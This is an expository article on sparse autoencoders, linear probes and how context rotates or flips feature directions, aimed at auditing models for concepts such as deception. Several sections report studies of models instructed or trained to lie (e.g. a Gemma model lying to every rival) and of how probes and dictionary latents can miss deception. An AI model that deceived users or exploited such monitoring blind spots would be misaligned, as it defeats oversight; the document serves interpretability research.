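# Sparse autoencoders and features that change with context

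## How a dictionary describes a model's activations, and what it assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a short list of entries from a dictionary, which people can then try to name. The SAE learns this dictionary from data, without a list of concepts to look for. Engineers have used such dictionaries to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026).

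A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, holds one vector for each token, often a few thousand numbers long. These vectors are activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and SAEs most often work on it. Because the model's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, the vector for the last word of a paragraph also holds a good deal of information about the text before it.

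### Concepts as directions

No single entry of the residual stream need mean anything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, pointed out that one can transform such a space, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with quite different entries. The linear representation hypothesis therefore ties concepts to directions in the space, each present with some strength. In the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak give in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) as the usual one in SAE work, an activation $x$ is

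$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, a_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. If a text is in French and asks a question, its activation is the offset plus some amount of the French direction, some of the question direction, and whatever else is going on.

The idea that models store concepts linearly goes back to the word vectors of 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out near "queen". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats that older form, about differences between words, as distinct from but related to the newer one, about sums of attributes. Researchers have since found directions in language models that track place, date and the truth of a statement, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects these findings. The way networks work also supports the idea,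 because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in a single step, as Elhage and colleagues observed, and could not do so if the model stored it in some other way.

The name "linear representation hypothesis" covers more than one claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that people often conflate. One is that the activation is a weighted sum of directions. The other is that a linear probe, which is a fixed vector, can read each concept's strength by a dot product. The direction that represents a concept in the sum can differ from the probe that best reads it. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the cat probe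 still works perfectly because it is perpendicular to the happy direction.

Elhage and colleagues wanted activations to decompose into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They put this condition first, and it is the important one when features might change with context. A French feature would violate it if its direction in prose differed from its direction in chat transcripts.

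### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If each concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a model with a few thousand dimensions could represent only a few thousand concepts, which is surely too few for a model that writes about so many subjects. Superposition is a proposed explanation in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

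Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so the presence of one looks like a little of the other. Sparsity keeps this tolerable, since most pairs of features seldom occur together. Garg and colleagues calculated how many features a layer can represent this way. If at most $k$ features are present at once and linear probes must read them all, the width a layer needs grows roughly with $k^2$ but only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so the total can be exponential in the width. (If the probes need not be linear, roughly $k$ replaces $k^2$.) This result describes capacity and doesn't establish how many features any trained model stores.

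### The autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of this kind, one can try to run the sum backwards and recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this with two maps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, a long list of nonnegative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry of the code belongs to one latent, and each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its entry in the code, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

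$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ that grows as the code gets less sparse, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents, the L0, directly.

Features are what the model itself represents, the $a_i$ and $f_i$ of the hypothesis, while latents are what the SAE learned. Whether the two match has to be investigated, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, keep the terms separate, as do Bolik and colleagues. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Researchers choose this number, the width of the dictionary, before training, so it is not a count of anything in the model.

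The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the early standard, sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the code's entries, which also shrinks the strengths of the latents that stay active.
- TopK, the design Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that $k$ is only an average. In their test some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.
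- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents itself.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a nesting requirement: the first block of latents must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger block that contains it, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.

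Decoder directions normally have length one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty needs this constraint because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values in the code and lengthening the directions to match, without switching off any latents.

### One reconstruction, with numbers

In a simple example, an activation has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120° apart. Shi and colleagues also analyse this arrangement. French text has the direction $(1, 0)$, questions $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and dogs $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The SAE has learned exactly these directions, has no offsets, and encodes by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting negative results to zero.

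A French text with strength 2 gives the activation $(2, 0)$. The dot products are 2, −1 and −1, the code is $(2, 0, 0)$, and the reconstruction is perfect. Three features can fit in two dimensions as long as only one is active at a time.

Now suppose the text is French with strength 2 and also a question with strength 1. The activation is $2(1,0) + 1(-0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87)$. The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is $(1.5, 0, 0)$. This code omits the question and understates the strength of French, and the reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. The encoder causes this error, since the code $(2, 1, 0)$ would rebuild the activation exactly with the same three directions, and a slower search over codes would find it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term amortization gap for the error that comes from replacing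 a search with a single pass through an encoder. Real SAEs learn separate encoder weights and offsets, which reduce such errors but don't generally remove them.

### One direction per latent, one token at a time

The encoder's only input is one token's activation. That activation already contains what attention has copied into it from other tokens, so context can change which latents fire and how strongly. But the decoder direction $d_i$ has no index for the token or the context, so a latent adds the same direction wherever it fires, and only its strength varies.

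In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model represents French in chat transcripts along a direction turned by 40°. French with strength 2 then gives $(1.53, 1.29)$ and the code $(1.53, 0.35, 0)$. The French latent has weakened, and the question latent fires on a text that contains no question. The reconstruction loses exactly a quarter of the squared length, as it did with the French question, so an auditor could not tell the two cases apart from the error alone. This activation is also identical to that of a text in ordinary prose with French at 2.27 and a question at 1.48, so no method that uses only the vector could separate them. An exact coincidence like this is much less likely with thousands of dimensions, but a fixed dictionary still has to describe a turned direction with the directions it has, or devote another latent to it.

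Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, made the token-by-token assumption precise. They rewrote SAE training as a statistical estimate and showed that it carries a prior under which the codes of successive tokens are independent draws from one distribution:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_t P(z_t).$$

The same prior assumes that the number of active latents follows one distribution throughout a text. Activations in the two language models examined don't fit this prior. A window of 500 preceding tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation, and the number of dimensions along which activations vary rose steadily with position in the text. An SAE can still give neighbouring tokens similar codes where that lowers the error, but the objective doesn't reward similarity itself. The growth in dimension is probably the bigger problem, at least for a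 TopK dictionary, which has to use the same number of latents late in a text as early on, even though the later activations vary along more dimensions.

The choice of encoder adds assumptions about the shape of concepts in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept cleanly only if some flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK separates concepts by angle and assumes that they all occupy the same number of dimensions. Some concepts fit neither description. Bhalla and colleagues found that activations for days of the week lie along a closed curve, which a single direction cannot trace by varying in strength.

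Recent evidence also supports the fixed-direction picture. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved that if activations are exact sparse sums, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, only one dictionary of that size and sparsity fits them. They also derived that SAEs should recover progressively more of the most common features as they grow, and tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger one, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that dictionaries are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence about context, because a latent can reappear in every dictionary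 and still cover its concept in only one kind of text. The latents that did not match across datasets could belong to concepts that one dataset lacks or to concepts whose direction differs between datasets, and counting matches cannot distinguish these cases.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe three ways the pressure to use few latents can distort the dictionary, even when every feature has a fixed direction.

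Feature splitting divides one feature among several latents, each active on some of the feature's occurrences. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but no general punctuation latent.

In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs that have its feature, because a more specific latent encodes that feature instead. For example, a latent for female names fires on Mary, Jane and Sarah but not on Lily, because a separate "Lily" latent also encodes that the name is female.

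Feature composition merges features that can occur separately into a single latent. For example, a dictionary with a latent for red triangles can represent a red triangle with one active latent instead of two separate ones for "red" and "triangle".

A feature whose direction changes with context adds a further cause of splitting, and there is a proof that training favours it.

### The auditor's question

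The latents in a dictionary usually come with labels. Someone, or more often a language model, has read the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and given it a label such as "deceiving the user". An auditor needs to know whether the model could still be representing deception when that latent doesn't fire, for example in a role-play, in Portuguese, in a code comment, or a hundred pages into a conversation. The label can't settle this, because it summarises cases where the latent fired, not cases where it should have fired but didn't. High evaluation scores are not enough either, since Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

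Finding out takes a series of tests. The first is whether the model's own representation of the concept changes with context. If it does, theory gives some idea of how dictionary training will have handled it. The auditor can then count the dictionary's latents that share the concept, see whether a group of them recovers a concept that varies continuously, and look for specific latents that have absorbed a general one. Further tests check whether latents for separate concepts combine as they should, and whether a latent fires and affects the output in the same way in contexts that weren't used to choose it. The results help determine which dictionary to use, including designs without fixed directions, and what an audit may conclude from it.

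## Finding out whether the model's representation of a concept changes with context

If a probe for French works on ordinary prose but fails on chat transcripts, several different changes in the model could explain the failure. The direction for French may have rotated, which is the hardest case for a fixed dictionary. Or the direction may have stayed the same while some inputs moved to the other side of it, as when the model comes to treat a false statement as true. A latent for truth would then still correctly indicate what the model treats as true, and would mislead only an auditor who used it to judge what is actually true. The activation may also move within a fixed subspace, as it does when a text turns from Monday to Thursday. Activations may also drift as text accumulates, because a late token carries more information than an early one, and this can happen without any change in how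 the model represents a concept.

Different measurements pick out these changes:

| Change | How it shows up |
|---|---|
| The direction rotates | Separate probes work in each context, but the angle between them exceeds the angle between two probes from the same context |
| Inputs change sides | A probe from the old context still sorts most inputs correctly, but reverses the ones that the new context is about |
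| The activation moves within a subspace | A few directions, the same for all contexts, are enough to locate the activation in each of them |
| Activations drift with text length | The number of dimensions along which activations vary, and their correlation with earlier tokens, depend on position in the text |

Real cases mix these changes. A rotation of 180° also looks exactly like every input changing sides, so one measurement is seldom enough.

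### What a probe reads after a rotation

Suppose a feature has strength $f$ along a unit vector $a$, and the probe is $a$ itself. In a new context the model represents the feature along $a_\theta$, which is $a$ turned by an angle $\theta$. If nothing else in the activation overlaps with the probe, it reads

$$a \cdot (f\,a_\theta) = f\cos\theta .$$

When the concept's direction is 60° from the probe's direction, the probe measures half the concept's strength, and at 90° it measures none of it. Past 90° the reading has the wrong sign, so inputs with the concept score below inputs without it.

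Researchers mostly report a probe's AUROC, which can hide much of this change. The AUROC is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it (0.5 is guessing). Suppose the average scores of the two groups are four standard deviations apart and the threshold is halfway between them. The AUROC is then 0.998 and recall is 98%. If the concept's direction rotates by 60°, the gap halves, assuming equal noise in all directions. The AUROC drops only to 0.92, but recall drops to 50% because the average input with the concept is now right at the threshold. Like the probe, an SAE's encoder takes a dot product and, in most designs, compares it with a threshold, so recall is a better guide than AUROC to what the SAE's dictionary will miss.

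A single probe trained on both contexts can detect the concept across them better than a probe trained on only one. If the concept's directions in the two contexts are separated by an angle $\theta$, the direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of $\cos(\theta/2)$ with each. This is 0.87 at 60° and 0.5 at 120°, and it reaches zero only at 180°.

Noise alone makes two estimates of the same direction differ, so the angle between probes from different contexts needs a baseline. If each estimate is the true direction plus independent noise as long as the direction itself, their cosine in a high-dimensional space is about 0.5, which looks like a 60° rotation. A suitable baseline is the angle between two probes trained on separate halves of the data for one context.

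Plain cosine has a further weakness. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so an ordinary cosine compares two probes mostly in dimensions that hardly affect their readings. They weighted each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}},$$

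where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations in the new context. This weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, against 56% for the plain one. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, then derived the relationship mathematically and confirmed it in three models. It needs labelled examples from the new context, and it weakens for probes that simply take the difference between two group averages.

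### Factuality over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, represents factuality as a conversation proceeds. To balance the true answers between yes and no, they had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. They gave Gemma every question with both possible answers and recorded the activation on the word "Yes" or "No", so they could see how the model represents even an answer it would not have given.

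On generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, they trained a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers. With $\phi(q,a)$ as its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, they summarised each set of questions by

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the non-factual one. A negative margin means that, on balance, the regression ranks the wrong answers higher. Anything that raises or lowers both answers equally cancels out.

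In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues used a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model then answers two questions incorrectly. The instruction alone shrank the margin considerably, and adding the example answers made it negative. A direction for ethics also flipped. The researchers point out that a regression trained only on ordinary prompts could be tracking the answer that fits the context rather than the true answer, since the two are the same in ordinary prompts. For their later experiments, they therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and looked for a direction that identified true answers in both settings.

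Even this more robust direction flipped over longer conversations. The researchers took two conversations produced by another model and replayed them to Gemma as its own past turns. In one, a published exchange, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it explains the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Margins on generic questions stayed roughly the same, but margins on questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95% after either conversation, while its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions. The chakra result is clearer, because the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute.

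Talking to Gemma directly, instead of replaying a script, gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Two science-fiction stories that the user had asked for, one about a language model gaining consciousness and one about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect on questions about their subjects. Adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier answers, moved the margin much of the way back but did not make it positive again. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion one showed hardly any, so an auditor has no reason to expect the problem to go away in a larger model.

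The effect of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, also depended on the point in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues used a direction from the token before the answer that makes "yes" more likely when there is no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, its effect was much the same before and after, so a direction that keeps its effect through one long conversation may not keep it through another.

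### What a flipped projection can mean

If the whole factuality direction had turned by more than 90°, the generic questions would have flipped too. They didn't, so it seems more likely that particular statements switched between the factual and non-factual sides in these conversations. This isn't certain, because Lampinen and colleagues used one fixed regression per experiment, which couldn't detect a rotation confined to the topic under discussion.

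Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that Gemma was playing a role, and that what it represents as true follows the role without any deeper change in what it knows. The argument experiment supports this view, because a change in knowledge would be unlikely to reverse with every message. Whichever explanation is right, a latent labelled "this is false" would fail to fire on a falsehood that fits the role, so the distinction matters less to an auditor than it might seem.

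The remaining possibility is that the probe never measured factuality. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials the truth and the answer that the task prescribes are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials may be tracking either. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is one minus its AUROC for the other. In a Gemma 2 model that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was still linearly readable, so the low score did not show that the model had inverted or hidden it. However, the prompt states the bit outright, so the probes trained on both kinds of trial may have been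 reading a retained copy of the input.

Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training data are the same kind of remedy. They rule out a probe that only follows the expected answer under that one instruction, but they don't rule out every stand-in for truth. For example, a probe for "what this character would ordinarily hold to be true" would pass on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, then flip once the character starts to believe in chakras.

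Training a new probe for each context can make a representation seem to change more than it does. Jayabahu tried 14 different instructions to deceive on an unmodified Llama model. New probes trained on each instruction's ally trials had AUROCs for truth on rival trials anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained once under a reference instruction, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rival trials, so most of the apparent change came from fitting new probes. But a fixed probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu applied directions from the stated-bit game to a version in which the model had to infer the bit, their AUROCs fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

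Failed transfer between contexts is also ambiguous. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct on seven question sets. The cosine similarities between the probes were mostly below 0.5, and less aligned probes transferred worse. Azizian and colleagues concluded that each task has its own direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues dispute that inference. Their probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. However, one probe trained on all the data worked in every case. They take this to show that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of lie doesn't find it.

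A joint probe can succeed even if the model uses a different direction for each task, so its success is only weak evidence of a shared one. If seven perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each task, are added and the sum is scaled to length one, it picks up each task's signal at $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 38%, of full strength, which is plenty when there is little noise. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven sets did about as well as summing the separate probes, as would happen if the directions were perpendicular. A stricter test leaves one task out of training, because a sum of the other tasks' directions would not be expected to work on it. Azizian and colleagues' probes did much worse on the task left out. In the truthfulness experiments, Ying and colleagues also found narrow directions, which predicted truth in one domain and fell towards chance in others. So models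 probably have both general and narrow directions for truth, and a dictionary may have learned either.

### Angles between contexts, layer by layer

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context rotates a model's representation of truth. For each statement, they took the difference between the model's activations just before the true completion and just before the false one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. In all four models, the two difference vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them either stayed steady or grew again, depending on the passage. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

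The right angles in the early layers probably mean little, because factuality is hard to read in those layers and each vector comes from just two activations. The comparison with irrelevant text is more informative. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random characters, random words or unrelated passages did. In the two smallest models, irrelevant text mostly turned the vector at least as far as relevant text did. An auditor who only compared the vector with and without context would have attributed all of that turning to the meaning of the text.

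In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the factuality direction in a model told to be honest with the direction in the same model told to lie. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9, passed through a right angle and ended up almost opposite. This pattern held across many wordings of the instruction, but it didn't appear when the model answered wrongly out of ignorance. A similar pattern appeared for left and right when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

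Yang and colleagues call this rotation, but two fixed directions would give the same curve. Suppose each layer holds truth with strength $t$ along one direction, and the answer the model is about to give with strength $r$ along another, perpendicular one. When the model is honest the two agree, so the difference between true and false statements is $(t, r)$. When it lies the answer reverses and the difference is $(t, -r)$. The cosine between them is

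$$\frac{t^2 - r^2}{t^2 + r^2},$$

which falls from 1 through 0 to −1 as the planned answer grows stronger from layer to layer. Neither direction has moved. Jayabahu's results fit this account, since probes trained on ally trials read the truth in middle layers and inverted only later, while truth stayed readable throughout for probes trained on both. The two accounts have very different consequences for a dictionary. Under the fixed-direction account, one latent for truth and one for the planned answer would do for both contexts.

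Comparing contexts at one layer is also different from comparing layers in one context. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes from different early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers are more alike. In early layers, probes mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Differences between layers don't affect an SAE trained on only one of them, but the choice of layer matters. In Yang and colleagues' model, an SAE trained on layer 8 might find one factuality direction for both honest and lying prompts, while one trained on layer 25 would find two nearly opposite directions.

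### Drift as the text grows

The rise in dimension with position and the share of variance that earlier tokens account for both describe activations as a whole. Lubana and colleagues took many passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and estimated the dimension separately at each position. For comparison, they built an artificial signal whose statistics don't change over time, and it showed almost no rise. The correlation between an activation and earlier ones also depended on the position in the text. They got the figure of up to 80% for 500 tokens by projecting each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it.

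Lubana and colleagues included a baseline for that percentage, which is necessary because 500 random directions in a 2,500-dimensional space would capture a fifth of the variance by chance. The dimension would also rise if concept directions stayed fixed and later tokens had more features present at once. So these results establish drift and give an auditor good reason to test late positions separately, but they don't show that any concept's direction rotates.

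Some changes in a model's representations closely follow the structure of the text. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B long lists of ordinary words generated by a random walk on a hidden 6 × 6 grid, with one word per square. As the model gradually learned which words were neighbours, the path of its activations from token to token became straighter, and this straightening closely tracked its predictions. In question-and-answer prompts with a few worked examples, straightening was inconsistent and unrelated to whether the model solved the task. Earlier work with the same kind of grid had found that the words' representations rearranged to match it. An arbitrary list can thus give "apple" and "car" a relation that they have in no other text, so a dictionary trained on ordinary prose would have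 had no examples of it to learn from.

Representations often change in a more orderly way. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes models' changing beliefs about a story as smooth paths through a low-dimensional space. Linear probes can read the coordinates of this space, so a small, fixed set of directions is enough to track the beliefs. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion in the prompt moves the internal state towards a stable limit, which differs from question to question. If this holds more widely, an auditor can lengthen a context until the readings level off and needn't test every length.

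A change of context doesn't appear to add the same vector to every word's representation, so subtracting one vector probably wouldn't remove its effect. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested about a thousand words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. The most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in how the words moved. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, which is discouraging because audits tend to be about things like deception. But part of each shift is presumably information about the new sentence, so the concept's own direction may have moved much less than the word did.

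### Correlated features

A probe's reading can change even when every feature's direction is fixed, because features that often occur together tend to have overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the networks placed related words near each other. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side. This overlap helps in typical text, where December is evidence for Christmas, but it causes errors when one appears without the other. An article about Christmas shopping in July would somewhat raise the reading of a December probe, and an auditor could mistake this for a change in the representation.

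Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why the months form a circle in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and they proved that word embeddings trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained when they deleted every sentence that mentions two months, because other words, such as those for seasonal events, carry the same information. This suggests that what a model learns in training is stable. But because the months lie on a circle, the direction estimated for "a month" depends on which months are in the sample. If one context mentions mostly January and another mostly July, the two estimates will point to opposite sides of the circle even if context has no effect on the representation.

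### Which contexts to sample and which controls to run

An audit should place the same test items in each context it is meant to cover. For a concept like deception, these contexts would include an empty prompt, an instruction that reverses the expected answer, a role the model itself plays, the opposing role, and a plainly fictional story. Each conversation needs some items on its topic and some unrelated ones, because only comparing the two can distinguish a general rotation of the concept's direction from particular statements switching sides along it. The items should appear at positions from the first few hundred tokens up to the longest context in use. The activations should come from the layer the dictionary was trained on.

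The controls then deal with the ways a probe can mislead:

1. Train two probes on separate halves of the data for one context. The angle between them is the noise floor for every other angle.
2. Replace the context with unrelated text of the same length, and with shuffled words.
3. Score both a probe from the plain context and a newly trained one on the same held-out items in each new context. Report recall at a fixed threshold along with the AUROC.
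4. Include training examples where the concept and its likely stand-ins disagree. For truth, the stand-ins are the answer the prompt calls for and the word the model is about to produce.
5. Leave out each context in turn when training a joint probe.
6. Match the values of the concept across contexts, such as the mix of months or the share of negated sentences.

If the probe from the plain context keeps its recall in every context and the angles stay near the noise floor, the model represents the concept in much the same way in all of them. If a latent still stops firing in one of those contexts, the dictionary is at fault, and a better one might fix the problem. If the angles are well above the noise floor and the stand-ins don't explain them, no single decoder direction can fit the concept in all the contexts.

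## Why training splits a changing feature into several latents

When a concept's direction changes with context, a sparse autoencoder has to represent it using latents with fixed directions. The arrangement with the lowest training loss is usually a set of latents that each cover only some of the contexts.

### One feature in two contexts

Suppose a feature always has strength 1 but points along the unit vector $a_A$ in context A and along $a_B$, 60° away, in context B. Both contexts are equally common. Three dictionaries could describe this feature.

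The smallest has one latent on the bisector, 30° from each direction. Its best strength is cos 30° = 0.866, and it misses a remainder of length sin 30° = 0.5, so 25% of the squared length goes unexplained in both contexts. Another dictionary has one latent along $a_A$ and one along $a_B$. It reconstructs the feature exactly, with only one of the two active at a time. The last keeps a general latent on the bisector $m$ and corrects it along a perpendicular direction $e$, with a sign that depends on the context:

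$$a_A = 0.866\,m + 0.5\,e, \qquad a_B = 0.866\,m - 0.5\,e .$$

This is also exact, but codes can't be negative, so $e$ and $-e$ each need their own latent. Every token with the feature therefore has two active latents.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Sum of the code | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent on the bisector | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.866 | 0.207 |
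| One latent per context | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.095 |
| General latent plus context latents | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.366 | 0.127 |

The last column gives the lowest value of $\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$ after the strengths adjust to the penalty. Halving the squared error makes λ exactly the amount by which the penalty shrinks each active latent in this example. An auditor would probably prefer the dictionary with the general latent, because that latent fires for the concept in both contexts. But that dictionary's code sums to 1.366, compared with 1 for the context-specific pair, and has two active latents instead of one. Sparsity therefore favours the pair, whether training penalises the sum of the code or the number of active latents.

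Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a general version of this argument for the L1 penalty. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 penalty, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by adding latents aligned with these sums. Dorrell also shows that another latent would not lower the loss only if the residual on every input has length λ or less. The bisector latent fails this condition at any angle, because shrinkage alone leaves a residual of λ along the bisector, and the component of $a_A$ perpendicular to the bisector makes the residual longer. The context-specific pair meets the condition, with a residual of exactly λ.

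One might expect the overlap between the two context latents, whose cosine is 0.5, to count against them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only between latents that fire together. They measure the interaction of latents $i$ and $j$ by

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

which is zero for two latents that are never active on the same token, whatever the angle between them. They also show that in a simple SAE, whose encoder reuses the decoder directions and has no offsets, training pushes latents towards right angles only if they fire together. That simple encoder couldn't keep the pair apart, since an input along $a_A$ has a dot product of 0.5 with $a_B$ and would activate both latents. With separate encoder weights the problem disappears: $\tfrac43(a_A - \tfrac12 a_B)$ gives 1 on $a_A$ and 0 on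 $a_B$.

### When the pair does not form

A small angle doesn't reverse the preference for the pair, but it makes the saving tiny. With $c = \cos(\theta/2)$, replacing the bisector latent by the pair lowers the loss on each token by

$$(1-c)\left(\frac{1+c}{2} - \lambda\right),$$

which is positive whenever the bisector latent fires at all. At λ = 0.1 the saving is 0.112 for an angle of 60° and 0.0034 for 10°. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and at 10° almost any other use of the extra one would save more. This is harmless for an audit, since the single latent then misses less than 1% of the squared length in either context.

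A rare context can cause a much worse failure that barely affects the average reconstruction error. Suppose the directions are 60° apart, as before, but only 1% of the feature's occurrences are in context B. The best single latent then lies a quarter of a degree from $a_A$. Averaged over all occurrences, it misses 0.75% of the squared length. This is about the same as in the harmless 10° case, so the average error can't be used to tell the two cases apart, and adding a latent for B would reduce that error very little. But within context B the latent misses 75%, and its strength is only half what it is in A. If its threshold is above that strength, it won't fire in B.

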